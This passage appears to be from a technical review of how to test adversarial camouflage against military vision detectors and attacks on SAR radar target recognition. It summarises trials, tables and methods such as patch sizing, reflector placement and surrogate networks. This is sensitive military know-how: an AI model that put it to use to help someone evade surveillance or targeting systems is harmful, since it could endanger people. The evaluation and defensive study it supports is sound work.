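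## Testing camouflage on vehicles, ships and people

A pattern that defeats a recogniser when digitally pasted into an image may fail when printed, wrapped round a vehicle and filmed from a distance. To find out where it stops working, testers try it in a rendered scene, then on a scale model, then on a full-size object. They should keep the pattern, the recogniser and the scoring the same throughout, or they can't tell what changed the results.

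### From a rendered scene to a full-size vehicle

| Step | What it adds | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Rendered scene | The shape of the surface, with simulated angles, distances and weather | Real ink, light and cameras |
| Scale model | Printed colours, gloss, a real lens and sensor noise | Long distances, haze, dirt and driving |
| Full-size object | Outdoor light, motion, and uncovered parts such as windows and wheels | Usually, enough vehicles and repeats, because each one is expensive |

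Colour is often the first thing to go wrong when a pattern is printed, because a printer can't reproduce every colour a screen can. Designers allow for this with a non-printability score, which adds up the distance between each pixel's colour and the nearest colour the printer can make. A low score means the printed colours should be close to the design, but sunlight and the camera can still change them. To measure how much of the pattern's effect is lost to ink alone, testers can photograph a printed sample under controlled light, put the measured colours back into the rendered scene and run the recogniser again.

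With a scale model, testers can use a real camera at low cost. At half a metre, a 1:24 model of a car fills as much of the image as the real car would at 12 metres. Errors scale by the same factor, so a sticker 1 millimetre out of place on the model corresponds to an error of 2.4 centimetres on the car. Haze and camera shake don't scale down with the model.

Projecting camouflage onto a physical model is a step between rendering it and printing it. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) projected camouflage onto 3D-printed vehicle models and photographed them with a smartphone. They first projected the unaltered vehicle's own appearance, which hardly changed the detector's confidence, and then the computed camouflage, which clearly lowered it. A projector lets testers switch patterns without touching the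 model or the camera, so the photographs are almost identical apart from the pattern. But projected light behaves differently from paint in the sun, and the method computes each camouflage for a single photograph, without accounting for other viewpoints.

Distance matters more than anything else for a fine pattern. Van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 study of military vehicle footage from the Dutch research organisation TNO, give a formula for how wide a vehicle appears:

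width in pixels = *f* × (|sin α| × vehicle length + |cos α| × vehicle width) ÷ distance

Here α is the angle between the vehicle's heading and the line to the camera, and *f* is the focal length in pixels, which equals half the image width divided by the tangent of half the field of view.

Suppose a camera produces images 1,920 pixels wide with a 40-degree field of view, so *f* is about 2,640. A Ural truck about 7.4 metres long, seen from the side at 400 metres, is 49 pixels wide, and a 30-centimetre stripe on it is 2 pixels wide. If the recogniser first shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide, the truck is 16 pixels wide and the stripe less than one, so black and white stripes merge into grey. A test at 20 metres would miss this effect, because the same stripe would still be 13 pixels wide after shrinking.

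Motion has a similar effect. A truck crossing the view at 60 kilometres an hour moves 3 centimetres during an exposure of 1/500 of a second. At dusk, when the camera might need 1/50 of a second, the truck moves 33 centimetres, and vertical stripes 30 centimetres wide blur into each other.

*Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues, 2020) summarises an earlier experiment at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that degraded computed camouflage patterns on photographs of warships. The patterns withstood added noise and clutter better than a loss of contrast or resolution. Haze lowers contrast and distance lowers resolution, so if the finding holds for other patterns, both should weaken computed camouflage faster than sensor noise does.

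### Plain, ordinary and computed

At every step, testers need to compare the same object plain, in ordinary camouflage and in the computed pattern. Suppose a recogniser finds 90 per cent of plain trucks, 75 per cent of trucks in standard army camouflage and 60 per cent of trucks in a computed pattern. Without the middle figure, testers would attribute the full 30-point drop to the computed pattern, even though camouflage that any army already has accounts for half of it. Only the other 15 points matter to an adversary deciding whether to compute a pattern.

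The ordinary camouflage should use the same material as the computed pattern and cover the same parts of the vehicle. If the computed pattern is on matt film and the ordinary camouflage is glossy paint, the test compares finishes as well as patterns. If the colours also differ, a fourth version with the computed pattern's colours in a random arrangement would show whether the colours or their arrangement caused the difference in recognition.

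Løkken and colleagues used controls of this kind in their work on ships, although they only added patterns digitally to photographs. They trained neural networks to tell military from civilian ships, some on 93,000 images of many ship types and others on 3,600 images of frigates and cruise ships. They marked an area on each frigate for the pattern and, before testing the computed patterns, filled it with a piece of a cruise ship and then with a checkerboard. The networks still confidently classified the frigates as military, so neither covering part of the hull nor adding a real piece of a civilian ship was enough to fool them.

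A computed pattern of stripes easily fooled the network it was designed for. But each test used only six photographs of frigates, and the networks could assign only two classes. A military recogniser that first has to find a ship, and can also label it "unknown", might make different errors. Løkken and colleagues also computed a pattern against four networks at once. The goal was only to reduce each network's confidence that the ship was military to below 25 per cent, which makes sense if the system raises an alarm only when its confidence is high.

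A clothing experiment shows how much a control can change the interpretation of a result. In *AdvTiles*, Wang, Long and colleagues (2026) computed a camouflage pattern from small tiles and made it into a shirt and trousers. They defined the attack success rate as the share of all people that the detector missed. In digital tests with a computer model of a person, they compared the pattern with a control, a random camouflage pattern.

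| Distance | Missed in random camouflage | Missed in computed pattern | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 16.8% | 95.9% | 79 points |
| 4.5 m | 24.0% | 94.4% | 70 points |
| 6 m | 30.1% | 93.0% | 63 points |
| 7.5 m | 30.1% | 71.8% | 42 points |
| 9 m | 32.2% | 60.8% | 29 points |

At 9 metres, the computed pattern hid 61 per cent of people and random camouflage hid 32 per cent. The computed pattern's advantage was almost two thirds smaller than at 3 metres. If the trend continued, the two would perform about equally well not far beyond 9 metres. Five data points are too few to justify extrapolating that far, but the results give no reason to expect an effect at the distances from which a military drone watches soldiers.

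The physical test compared people wearing the new computed pattern, an older one called AdvCaT and ordinary camouflage, both indoors and outdoors. The new pattern's success rate was above 90 per cent at most viewing angles around the wearer, while ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. This is the best evidence in any of these trials that computing the pattern, rather than wearing camouflage of any kind, is what defeated a detector in front of a real camera. However, the main text doesn't report how many people wore the clothes, and all the results by distance come from digital tests.

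### Mapping where a pattern works

An effectiveness map is a grid of distances and viewing angles in which each cell shows how much a pattern lowers the detection rate. Testers measure the detection rate for all three versions of the object in every cell, then plot two maps. One shows the drop from the plain version to the computed one, and the other shows the drop from the ordinary version to the computed one. Testers should leave a cell blank if the recogniser rarely finds even the plain object there.

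*Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* contains the data for a detailed map of results by viewing angle. The researchers covered a simulated Audi E-Tron with a computed pattern rather than ordinary camouflage and placed the camera at eight elevation angles, from ground level to 60 degrees. At each elevation, the camera moved round the car in 2-degree steps, giving 180 directions per elevation and 1,440 views in total. The researchers also varied the distance from 5 to 15 metres and simulated noon, sunset, night, fog and rain.

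The study computed its pattern for the detector YOLOv3. The next table gives YOLOv3's average precision at each elevation. FCA is an earlier computed pattern that also covers the whole car.

| Camera elevation | Plain car | FCA | New pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.6% | 93.4% | 12.5% |
| 5° | 99.2% | 73.5% | 2.5% |
| 10° | 99.6% | 64.1% | 2.2% |
| 15° | 98.2% | 65.8% | 0% |
| 20° | 99.8% | 70.2% | 0% |
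| 30° | 96.2% | 39.8% | 0% |
| 45° | 85.4% | 10.5% | 0% |
| 60° | 45.3% | 3.3% | 0% |

FCA appears barely to work when photographed only from ground level but very effective when photographed only from 45 degrees, and its average over all eight elevations, 53 per cent, describes neither case. The column for the plain car also matters because it shows how much of a low score is due to the camouflage. The new pattern reduced the score to zero at both 20 and 60 degrees, but the loss was 100 points at 20 degrees and only 45 at 60, where the detector was already doing badly on the plain car.

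The physical test was much smaller than the simulation. The researchers printed the pattern on 1:24 models about 20 centimetres long and photographed them from all sides at three elevations and, separately, at three distances. They found it harder to fool the detector in real conditions than in simulation, and the pattern was again least effective when viewed from low down. The detector's average precision fell as the camera moved away. The researchers count this as better camouflage but attribute it mainly to the detector's difficulty with distant objects. Separating the two effects would require photographing a model without the pattern at each distance.

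A full map would be expensive to produce in a field test. Five distances, eight elevations and 12 directions make 480 cells, and three versions of the vehicle bring the total to 1,440. Testers might instead film a coarse grid with the real vehicle, then add cells where the simulated map changes sharply and a few where it shows no effect. If the coarse grid disagrees with the simulation, they shouldn't use the simulation to fill in the gaps.

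### A full-size car in printed film

In March 2026, Di, Cai and colleagues at the Xi'an Research Institute of High Technology in China published *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, reporting what they believe is the first measured test of computed camouflage covering a whole real car. They wrapped a Peugeot 307 saloon in matt plastic film. They had computed the pattern against YOLOv3 for a different model of car, so they had to fit it to the Peugeot panel by panel. They also enlarged it from a version meant for a 1:24 scale model, using a program that fills in missing detail.

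They took 394 images of the car with and without the film. The car faced north, south, east and west, and the photographers walked round it at two distances and also photographed it from a roof about two storeys up. They then ran the images through six detectors trained on COCO, a large public collection of everyday photographs. The table shows the share of cars that each detector missed, first plain and then camouflaged. For three detectors, it also shows results from rendered scenes and scale models.

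| Detector | Rendered | 1:24 model | Full-size car |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 28.8% → 59.5% | 31.6% → 19.8% | 3.9% → 17.0% |
| YOLOv8 | 29.2% → 63.2% | 39.7% → 47.3% | 4.7% → 10.5% |
| YOLO11 | – | – | 4.4% → 7.4% |
| RT-DETR | 13.1% → 63.3% | 32.8% → 62.8% | 0% → 2.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | – | – | 13.6% → 10.4% |
| SSD | – | – | 14.1% → 12.7% |

The camouflage had a much weaker effect on the real car than in the rendered scenes. Di and colleagues report that the effect fell by about 60 per cent, but that figure is for YOLOv5, the detector on which the film worked best. The increase in misses was 83 per cent smaller than in the rendered scenes for YOLOv8 and 95 per cent smaller for RT-DETR.

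The results for the scale models are harder to interpret. YOLOv5 missed fewer models with the camouflage than without it, but its precision fell from 97 to 45 per cent, so more than half of its detections were wrong. Counting only missed models would therefore make the pattern look ineffective. RT-DETR missed 30 percentage points more models with the camouflage, but hardly any more full-size cars, so testing only on scale models would have badly overestimated the threat to RT-DETR.

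In the full-size test, only the increases in miss rate for YOLOv5 and YOLOv8 are larger than chance would easily produce, assuming that about half the images show each version and that all the images are independent. Images of a single car are not independent, so even these increases are less certain than they look. About a week passed between the two sets of photographs because the film had to be made and fitted, and the light and camera positions changed. These changes may be why Faster R-CNN and SSD had lower miss rates with the camouflage. If the changes could lower one detector's miss rate by 3 points, they could also raise another's by as much.

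The test compared a painted car with one covered in patterned film, so nobody can tell how much a standard military pattern on the same film would have achieved. A second Peugeot in ordinary camouflage, or even in plain matt film, would have made the result much clearer.

Two smaller tests in the study did not even include an uncamouflaged car for comparison. In 200 images taken between late afternoon and dusk, YOLOv5 missed 7.6 per cent of the camouflaged cars, Faster R-CNN missed 0.5 per cent and SSD missed none. Di and colleagues conclude that poor light weakens the camouflage by hiding its fine detail. This is plausible, but Faster R-CNN missed 13.6 per cent of uncamouflaged cars in daylight, so the evening images must have been easier for some other reason, perhaps a shorter distance or a simpler background.

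Di and colleagues also took 26 photographs from a small drone. From above, YOLOv5 labelled the wrapped Peugeot a snowboard, Faster R-CNN labelled it a bottle, and two other detectors labelled it a mobile phone. They interpret this as a particular weakness to camouflage seen from overhead, where the wheels and windows are mostly hidden. However, detectors trained on everyday photographs often fail on plain cars seen from above. YOLOv3's score for the plain Audi had already halved at 60 degrees. In a RAND experiment, a Faster R-CNN trained only on COCO scored a mAP of zero on unaltered overhead images of cars. Photographs of the unwrapped Peugeot from the same drone would have shown whether the camouflage or the viewing angle caused the errors.

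### Why the field trials disagree

The RAND experiment was part of the best-known negative result. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a fuller account of the Jeep trial that Zhang and colleagues described. The drone filmed 22 video sequences, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres), and the main patches were 4 feet (1.2 metres) square. Each patch was meant to cause a cluster of false detections on itself and make detectors miss objects around it, but the team found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. Zhang and colleagues' report is slightly more favourable to the patches, since it mentions close-range frames in which detectors split the Jeep in two, though that was not the intended effect.

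A trial in Australia the year before had the opposite result. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, put printed patches on the roofs of three cars and filmed them from a tenth-floor balcony, 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. In the street below the balcony, the detector's average score for each car with the patch was 20 to 34 per cent of its average score without it. In a car park filmed by the drone, the figure was 21 per cent for a blue car, 51 per cent for a grey one and 75 per cent for a white one.

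Woo and Lee's 2026 paper repeats the Australian physical results for three cars in a street and a car park, so both papers rely on a single field trial and the later one does not independently confirm the earlier results. Its table credits the 2021 paper, and all 11 scores and the frame totals match. Its digital experiments are new.

The main physical trials differ in several ways at once.

| Trial | Distance | Area of pattern | Link between pattern and detector | Result |
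|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues, cars | 40 and 60 m, from above | 1.0 m² on the roof | Same detector, same places | Scores fell by 25 to 80% |
| Hartnett and colleagues, Jeep | Mostly 122 m, from above | 1.5 m² on the roof | Both the same and other detectors, new place | No successful frame |
| Di and colleagues, Peugeot | Two distances on the ground, and a low roof | Nearly the whole body | Other detectors, other car model | Misses changed by −3 to +13 points |
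| Wang and colleagues, clothing | Indoors and outdoors, all round | Shirt and trousers | Pattern computed for person detectors | Above 90% success at most angles |

Range partly explains why the Australian patches worked and the RAND ones failed. At 122 metres, a patch looks about half as wide as at 60 metres and a third as wide as at 40, if the cameras are the same. Pattern area can't explain the difference, because the RAND patches were larger.

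The size for which the designers computed the patches is probably a bigger factor. One RAND patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite images at 30 centimetres per pixel, or 48 metres on the ground, but the team printed it 1.2 metres wide, about 40 times smaller. In an example from Hartnett and colleagues, digitally shrinking a patch to 89.5 per cent of its size was enough to remove its effect. They allowed for changes of size when computing one of the patches, but only between half and double, and it made no noticeable difference. Du and colleagues computed each patch at roughly the size it would have on the car and varied its size, angle and brightness during the computation.

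Other explanations for the RAND failure are weaker. The unfamiliar landscape was not the main cause, since a patch pasted digitally into the desert footage did work. Printing did not ruin the patches' effect either, because the printed patches caused many false detections in close-up phone photographs. When the patches were on the Jeep, even a phone photograph showed no false detections on them, which suggests that size or lighting was the problem.

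The Australian team also gave its attacker more help, with full access to the detector and patches computed on photographs of the same street and car park where they were later tested. An enemy would seldom have such access or photographs. The Peugeot trial was more realistic in this respect, because its pattern was computed for one detector and tested on others. The pattern's effect shrank from YOLOv5 to YOLOv8 to YOLO11. The viewing angle also put the pattern at a disadvantage, since most of the images showed the wheels, windows and headlights, which the film didn't cover, whereas a camera above a car sees mainly the roof.

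The studies disagree partly because they measure success differently. A car that scores 0.90 without a patch and keeps 75 per cent of that score with one scores 0.675. At a threshold of 0.5, the operator still sees the detection, so the patch has failed by RAND's standard. If the car keeps only 20 per cent, its score falls to 0.18 and the operator no longer sees the detection. The patches in the Australian trial therefore succeeded on some cars and nearly failed on others.

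The computed pattern may have contributed nothing to some of the near-failures. In digital tests in the car park, a patch of random colours lowered the scores by 51 per cent on average. The printed patches on the grey and white cars did no better, lowering them by 49 and 25 per cent. In the street, the computed pattern does seem to have had a real effect, because the printed patches lowered the scores by 66 to 80 per cent and the random digital ones by only 29 per cent. A proper comparison would have required printing the random patches too.

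The car park results also can't separate the effect of the car from that of the light, because the blue car, which showed the largest effect, stood in shade and the other two stood in the sun. The street results allow a cleaner comparison, since the grey and white cars were each tested in both. Light made almost no difference for the parked grey car, which kept 25 per cent of its score in sun and 26 per cent in shade. The patch worked better in shade on the white car, which kept 20 per cent of its score there and 29 per cent in sun. The patch was less effective on the grey car when it was driving, but still cut its score to 34 per cent.

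The trials show that a roof patch can hide a car from a known detector at several tens of metres if it is the right size, and that computed clothing can hide a person from a nearby camera. None of them shows computed camouflage hiding a vehicle from a camera more than 100 metres away, and the one serious attempt failed. The Australian and RAND trials used detectors that are now years out of date. Their findings about size and distance still hold because they depend on optics, but their success rates are a poor guide to how camouflage would perform against current systems.

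### Thermal cameras and military footage

Van Lier and colleagues' study appears to contradict this conclusion, since it reports success against military vehicles at up to 4,500 metres. It uses a US video collection made for developing target recognition. Nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry vehicle and a pickup truck, each drove round a circle 100 metres across at about 16 kilometres an hour. A visible-light camera filmed them by day, and a mid-wave infrared camera, which records heat, filmed them by day and night. The distances ranged from 1,000 to 5,000 metres in steps of 500 metres, but the study left out the 5,000-metre footage.

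The researchers trained YOLOv3 on the footage, then computed a single pattern to lay over the whole image that changed no pixel by more than 8 brightness levels out of 255. A pattern computed only on vehicles at 1,500 metres cut the detector's mAP by a median of more than 95 per cent at the other distances. A pattern computed only on the BMP-2 and a civilian car had the same effect on the other seven vehicles.

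These results don't measure camouflage, because the pattern was laid over the whole image rather than painted on the vehicle. An adversary would need access to the camera or its data stream to do this, and Van Lier and colleagues call full access to the system a worst case with a generally low probability. The overlaid pattern also stays the same size in the image however far away the vehicle is, whereas a painted pattern would shrink with the vehicle. That difference is enough to explain why one pattern could work at every distance here, while RAND's patch stopped working after losing a tenth of its size.

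The footage is still a good model for a camouflage trial. A vehicle driving in a circle shows the camera every side within a minute, and repeating the circle at fixed distances fills an effectiveness map row by row. The researchers trained separate detectors on visible-light, daytime thermal and night-time thermal images, so they could see each sensor's weaknesses separately. In a physical test, testers would repeat every circle with the vehicle plain, in ordinary camouflage and in the computed pattern.

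Thermal tests need extra controls because a vehicle's temperature changes during the test. An hour of driving can change a tank's thermal image more than switching camouflage patterns does. Testers should fix how long the engine runs before each pass and record the temperatures of the vehicle, the ground and the air. They should also run passes at several times of day, because around sunrise and sunset a parked vehicle and the ground can reach the same temperature, and the vehicle then almost vanishes from the thermal image even without camouflage.

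The covering's material can also change the result, whatever the pattern. A layer of film or netting may insulate a warm panel or heat up in the sun, so the plain vehicle should have a plain layer of the same material. Testing a vehicle with no layer as well would show how much the material matters. The results of the visible-thermal clothing study mentioned earlier can't be carried over from pedestrians to vehicles, whose engines and exhausts are far hotter than skin.

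When a drone carries both visible and thermal cameras, testers should score each one separately and then the combined system. A pattern that hides a truck from the visible camera is of little use if the thermal camera still finds it, unless the software reports a target only when both cameras detect it.

### What people see

Bright computed patterns may hide a vehicle from software but make it obvious to people. If a human operator watches the same video, the adversary could be worse off than with plain green paint. A complete camouflage test therefore includes human observers.

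Fang and colleagues, including researchers from the US Army's laboratory, tried to solve this problem by computing camouflage that matches the surroundings. One version copies the area right next to the vehicle, and another copies something typical of the scene, such as grass beside a motorway. On aerial photographs from New Zealand, the first version cut the average precision of a Faster R-CNN detector from 98 to 18 per cent.

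Fang and colleagues then asked people to compare the new camouflage with that of two older methods. People preferred the new method in 53 per cent of cases for the version based on the immediate surroundings, and in 85 per cent for the version based on the scene. The researchers take this as evidence that the camouflage is stealthy, but they asked which vehicle best matched the reference area, not whether people could find the vehicle. In car parks, the reference was a tree, and a car that looks like foliage may stand out on bare asphalt.

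A better test measures whether people find the vehicle. Observers look at the same images as the software, on the kind of screen an operator would use and with a time limit, and mark any vehicle they see. Some images must contain no vehicle, because otherwise an observer who marks something every time gets a perfect score. People remember where the truck was, so each observer should see only one of the three versions of each scene, with the versions divided evenly among observers.

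The results might look like this (all numbers are invented). The last column assumes that the software and the observer make errors independently and that either one can raise the alarm.

| Version | Found by software | Found by observers | Found by either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain green | 90% | 85% | 98.5% |
| Ordinary camouflage | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Computed pattern | 40% | 95% | 97% |

The computed pattern is by far the best choice against a drone that selects its own targets, but ordinary camouflage works best against a drone with an attentive operator, where the computed pattern is hardly better than plain paint. An operator who relies on the software's prompts may look less carefully at the rest of the screen, so testers should also run the trial with the prompts switched on and measure how often the operator and software together find the vehicle.

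## Testing radar recognition of altered targets

Paint hardly affects synthetic aperture radar (SAR), so an adversary has to change how a vehicle reflects radio waves, for example by adding reflective objects or covering surfaces with a less reflective material. Few researchers have a radar aircraft, so nearly all published tests simulate these changes on a computer, and their results are reliable only if the simulation is accurate.

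Human checks help less with SAR images than with video because, as *SAIPAS* points out, people find SAR images hard to interpret. Users probably rely on software instead, so an adversary has less need to be subtle.

### From echoes to pixels

A SAR pixel is calculated from radar echoes, whereas a camera pixel records the light from one small part of the scene. The radar sends out pulses as it moves and records the strength and phase of each echo (phase is the point in the wave's cycle at which the echo arrives). A computer then combines the echoes so that those from one small patch of ground add up in one place in the image. In the public MSTAR images, such a patch is about 30 centimetres across.

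Because waves can cancel each other, the sum of the echoes from a patch depends on distances much smaller than the patch. The MSTAR radar had a wavelength of about 3.1 centimetres. If two equally strong reflectors in the same patch are the same distance from the radar, their echoes arrive in step, and the combined wave is twice as high as either alone. Moving one reflector 8 millimetres further away lengthens its echo's round trip by about half a wavelength, so the echoes cancel. A strong reflector's echo also spills into neighbouring pixels. The vehicle casts a shadow behind it, from which almost no echo returns.

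An attack that edits the finished radar image might brighten one pixel slightly, darken the next and draw a faint pattern in the shadow, a combination that no object on the ground would produce. Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, object that researchers who borrowed such attacks from photography never established which radar signals the altered pixels would correspond to.

### Four levels of realism

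| Level | What changes | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel changes | Brightness values in a finished image | Any link to an object on the ground |
| Modelled reflecting points | A program adds the computed image of a few reflectors to a measured image | Echoes that bounce between reflector and vehicle, and usually other viewing angles |
| Simulated raw signals | The echoes, before a computer forms the image | Whatever the simulator gets wrong about the vehicle, the ground or the radar |
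| Measured objects | A real vehicle, which a radar then images | Usually, enough vehicles and flights |

A test that alters raw radar signals can still be unrealistic. Slides by Majumder (2024), *Adversarial ML Radar Literature*, describe a 2020 study that used two datasets. The researchers altered the finished images in MSTAR. For CV Domes, a set of simulated civilian vehicles, they altered the recorded signals and then formed images from them. The second method accounts for the radar's processing, but the changes need not match anything an adversary could put on a car.

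Nobody has published a test at the fourth level. According to *SAIPAS* (November 2025), no one has demonstrated such an attack against a SAR system in flight, although the literature calls many simulated attacks "physical". RAND also added the corner reflectors in its radar experiment by computer.

### Reflecting points added to real images

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, moved from the first level to the second. They used an established formula to calculate how a reflecting point would look in an image from the MSTAR radar, given a few numbers such as its position, strength and length. A program adjusted these numbers to increase a neural network's error, then added the resulting points to a measured image. It could add at most three points, none brighter than the brightest part of the vehicle.

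The researchers trained eight networks on MSTAR's ten vehicle types under the standard condition. They then attacked 1,000 test images, 100 of each type, that all eight networks had classified correctly. Any error was therefore due to the added points, and their "fooling rate" is the same as the attack success rate. The program had white-box access to each network.

| Points added | Average success | Most robust network | Least robust network |
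|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.7% | 39.5% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 77.1% | 62.8% | 87.4% |
| 3 | 87.2% | 74.8% | 93.0% |

When the researchers computed three points using one network and tested them on the others, the average success rate fell to 25.7 per cent. An adversary without access to the network under attack would therefore have succeeded much less often, even with the same training images.

The limit on brightness also had a large effect. In a smaller test on 100 images, allowing a single point to be half a decibel brighter raised its average success rate from 46 to 69 per cent. One likely reason is that the software scales each image to its brightest pixel, so a point brighter than the vehicle dims the whole vehicle. A success rate for added reflectors means little unless the tester also reports the brightness limit.

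Peng and colleagues compared a single reflecting point with several pixel attacks of similar size. One of these was PGD, applied here to the whole image rather than to a patch. It succeeded on 42 per cent of images, but on only 3 per cent after a median filter, a common way to remove noise. The reflecting point's success rate fell much less, from 54 to 40 per cent. However, another pixel attack, which smoothed its changes over neighbouring pixels, still succeeded on 69 per cent of images after the filter, so surviving a filter does not prove that an attack is physically possible.

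The method still differs greatly from putting a reflector on a real vehicle. Peng and colleagues treat adding the two images as equivalent to adding the echoes, but they add brightness values, which contain no phase information. An added point can therefore brighten a pixel but never cancel an existing echo. The program also computes new points for each image, whereas a reflector fixed to a tank stays in place as the radar flies past.

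### Simulated echoes from a whole vehicle

Cui and colleagues simulated the echoes instead. They built three-dimensional models of vehicle types found in MSTAR from thousands of small surfaces, then used the RaySAR program to trace radar signals bouncing off these surfaces and form an image from the returns. The attack changed each surface's reflectivity, keeping it between that of the vehicle and that of the surrounding ground. Unlike Peng and colleagues, they computed one set of changes per vehicle for all viewing directions.

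The table shows the accuracy of one network, ResNet50, on 36 views of each vehicle, 10 degrees apart. The control changed the surfaces at random.

| Vehicle | Unaltered | Random changes | Computed changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2S1 howitzer | 100% | 89% | 3% |
| BRDM-2 scout car | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BTR-60 troop carrier | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| T-72 tank | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| ZIL-131 truck | 100% | 100% | 14% |
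| ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun | 100% | 100% | 81% |

Random changes, used as a control, did almost no harm, which makes this result convincing within the simulation. Cui and colleagues suggest that the BTR-60 resisted every attack because its outline and texture are distinctive. The network may also label any faint or unfamiliar image a BTR-60, which would make that vehicle look immune. Testers could check this by counting how often the network gives that label to the other altered vehicles or to empty ground.

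The effect also varied with viewing direction. Across ten networks, the changes to the T-72 succeeded on 84 per cent of views from one 60-degree sector and 48 per cent from another.

Cui and colleagues simulated the altered images they call "real physics" examples and did not measure any with radar. They also trained the networks only on simulated images. The training and test images came from the same set of views, spaced 1 degree apart, so the perfect accuracy on unaltered images is unsurprising. The simulator, RaySAR, approximates radar reflection with formulas for the reflection of light. The experiment is good evidence that changing the vehicle itself can defeat a network in principle, but the percentages may be very different for a network trained on measured images.

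*SAIPAS* looks for an arrangement of reflectors that works over a range of viewing angles, whereas earlier simulations assumed that the adversary knew the direction of the radar and could point every reflector straight at it. It calculates how each reflector's echo changes with angle and passes the signal through the radar's normal processing. With four reflectors and white-box access, the attack fooled a small network called AConvNet 69.1 per cent of the time. In the 2022 study, three points fooled the same type of network on 92 per cent of images. The two figures come from different calculations, but they fit the expectation that an adversary does worse without knowing where the radar will be.

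### An adversary without real radar images

Most of these tests give the adversary either the network or its training images. A real adversary would probably have neither, because armies guard their radar data. But the adversary knows the exact shape of its own vehicles and can simulate radar images of them.

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR*, tested how much such an adversary could achieve. They used SAMPLE, a US Air Force collection of 1,345 image pairs covering ten types of military vehicle. Each pair has a measured and a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. They trained eleven target networks on the measured images and a surrogate network on the simulated ones. Using only the surrogate and the simulated images, they computed pixel changes of up to 16 brightness levels out of 255,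 then added them to the matching measured images.

When the surrogate had learned without measured images, the most successful attack method fooled the target networks on 42.5 per cent of images. The best result with a surrogate trained on measured images was 79.5 per cent. Random noise within the same limit caused errors on less than 0.2 per cent of images. Lacking real data therefore nearly halved the adversary's success rate, but the attack remained a serious threat.

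The researchers then improved the surrogate without using any measured images. This raised the success rate of the best attack from 42.5 to 56 per cent, even though the surrogate's accuracy on measured images fell from 66 to 47 per cent. Training with noise had the opposite effect, raising accuracy to 91 per cent and lowering the success rate of a simpler attack from 25 to 18 per cent. Testers who play this adversary should therefore not choose their surrogate by its accuracy on measured images.

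Two features of the experiment limit how far its results apply to a real adversary. The target networks had already trained on the measured images used in the test, which partly explains why almost all of them scored 100 per cent on the unaltered versions. They may behave differently on images they have never processed. The adversary also had a matching simulated image for every measured one, so it in effect knew the viewing angle each time. Two attacks that used a single pattern for every image did not depend on this knowledge, and they succeeded on 26 and 28 per cent of images.

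In a small test with 100 images, the researchers replaced the pixel changes with three modelled reflecting points. These fooled four of the target networks 26 per cent of the time on average, or 35 per cent with the improved surrogate. In the 2022 study, points computed on one network fooled other networks about 26 per cent of the time, even though all the networks were trained on the same measured images. The data differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that with reflecting points, lack of access to the target network may hinder an attacker more than lack of real images. Keeping radar data secret makes such an attack harder, but a tester can't assume it will fail.

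### Networks trained to resist an attack

Adversarial training, a common defence, adds attacked images to the training set so that the network learns to classify them correctly. The 2022 study trained two versions of AConvNet this way, one with reflecting points and one with PGD, and tested each version against both attacks.

| Test | Ordinary training | Trained with reflecting points | Trained with PGD |
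|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 reflecting point | 39.6% | 80.8% | 39.3% |
| 3 reflecting points | 8.1% | 46.3% | 10.9% |
| PGD | 41.9% | 13.4% | 86.5% |

Training with PGD more than doubled the network's accuracy against PGD but made almost no difference against reflecting points. Training with reflecting points helped against them but made the network far more vulnerable to PGD. A tester who used only one attack would have chosen a defence that did not protect against the other. This is the strongest practical reason not to test with pixel changes in place of an altered vehicle.

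That result also helps interpret *ARMOR*, a 2026 radar study by Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues that is separate from the aerial car-detection defence of the same name mentioned earlier. The study aims to shrink networks to fit on small, low-power chips, such as those on a satellite, while keeping their robustness, which it defines as accuracy under PGD when no pixel changes by more than 8 levels out of 255.

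| Images | Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR vehicles | Attn-CNN | 97.6% | 75.7% |
| MSTAR vehicles | AlexNet | 92.3% | 75.4% |
| MSTAR vehicles | Two-Stream | 94.8% | 83.8% |
| FUSAR-Ship | Attn-CNN | 54.5% | 42.4% |

The shrinking works well by this measure. AlexNet became 18 times smaller and lost only 2.3 percentage points of accuracy under PGD. But the networks had been trained on the same attack, at the same strength, as the one used in the test, and *ARMOR* does not report a test with reflecting points. A buyer therefore can't use the 75.7 per cent to predict how the network would perform on a vehicle with reflectors attached, and the 2022 results suggest it could do very badly.

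PGD lowered Attn-CNN's accuracy by 22 percentage points on vehicles and 12 on ships, which was 22 per cent of its clean accuracy in both cases.

### Raising an alarm about altered images

A system can warn the operator that something is wrong with an altered image, even if it can't classify the image correctly. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) built such a detector with Bayesian neural networks, which have a range of plausible values for each weight instead of one fixed value. The system classifies the same image several times, drawing new weights each time. If the answers disagree, the image is probably unlike anything in the training data.

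The detector measures disagreement as

uncertainty of the average answer − average uncertainty of the separate answers.

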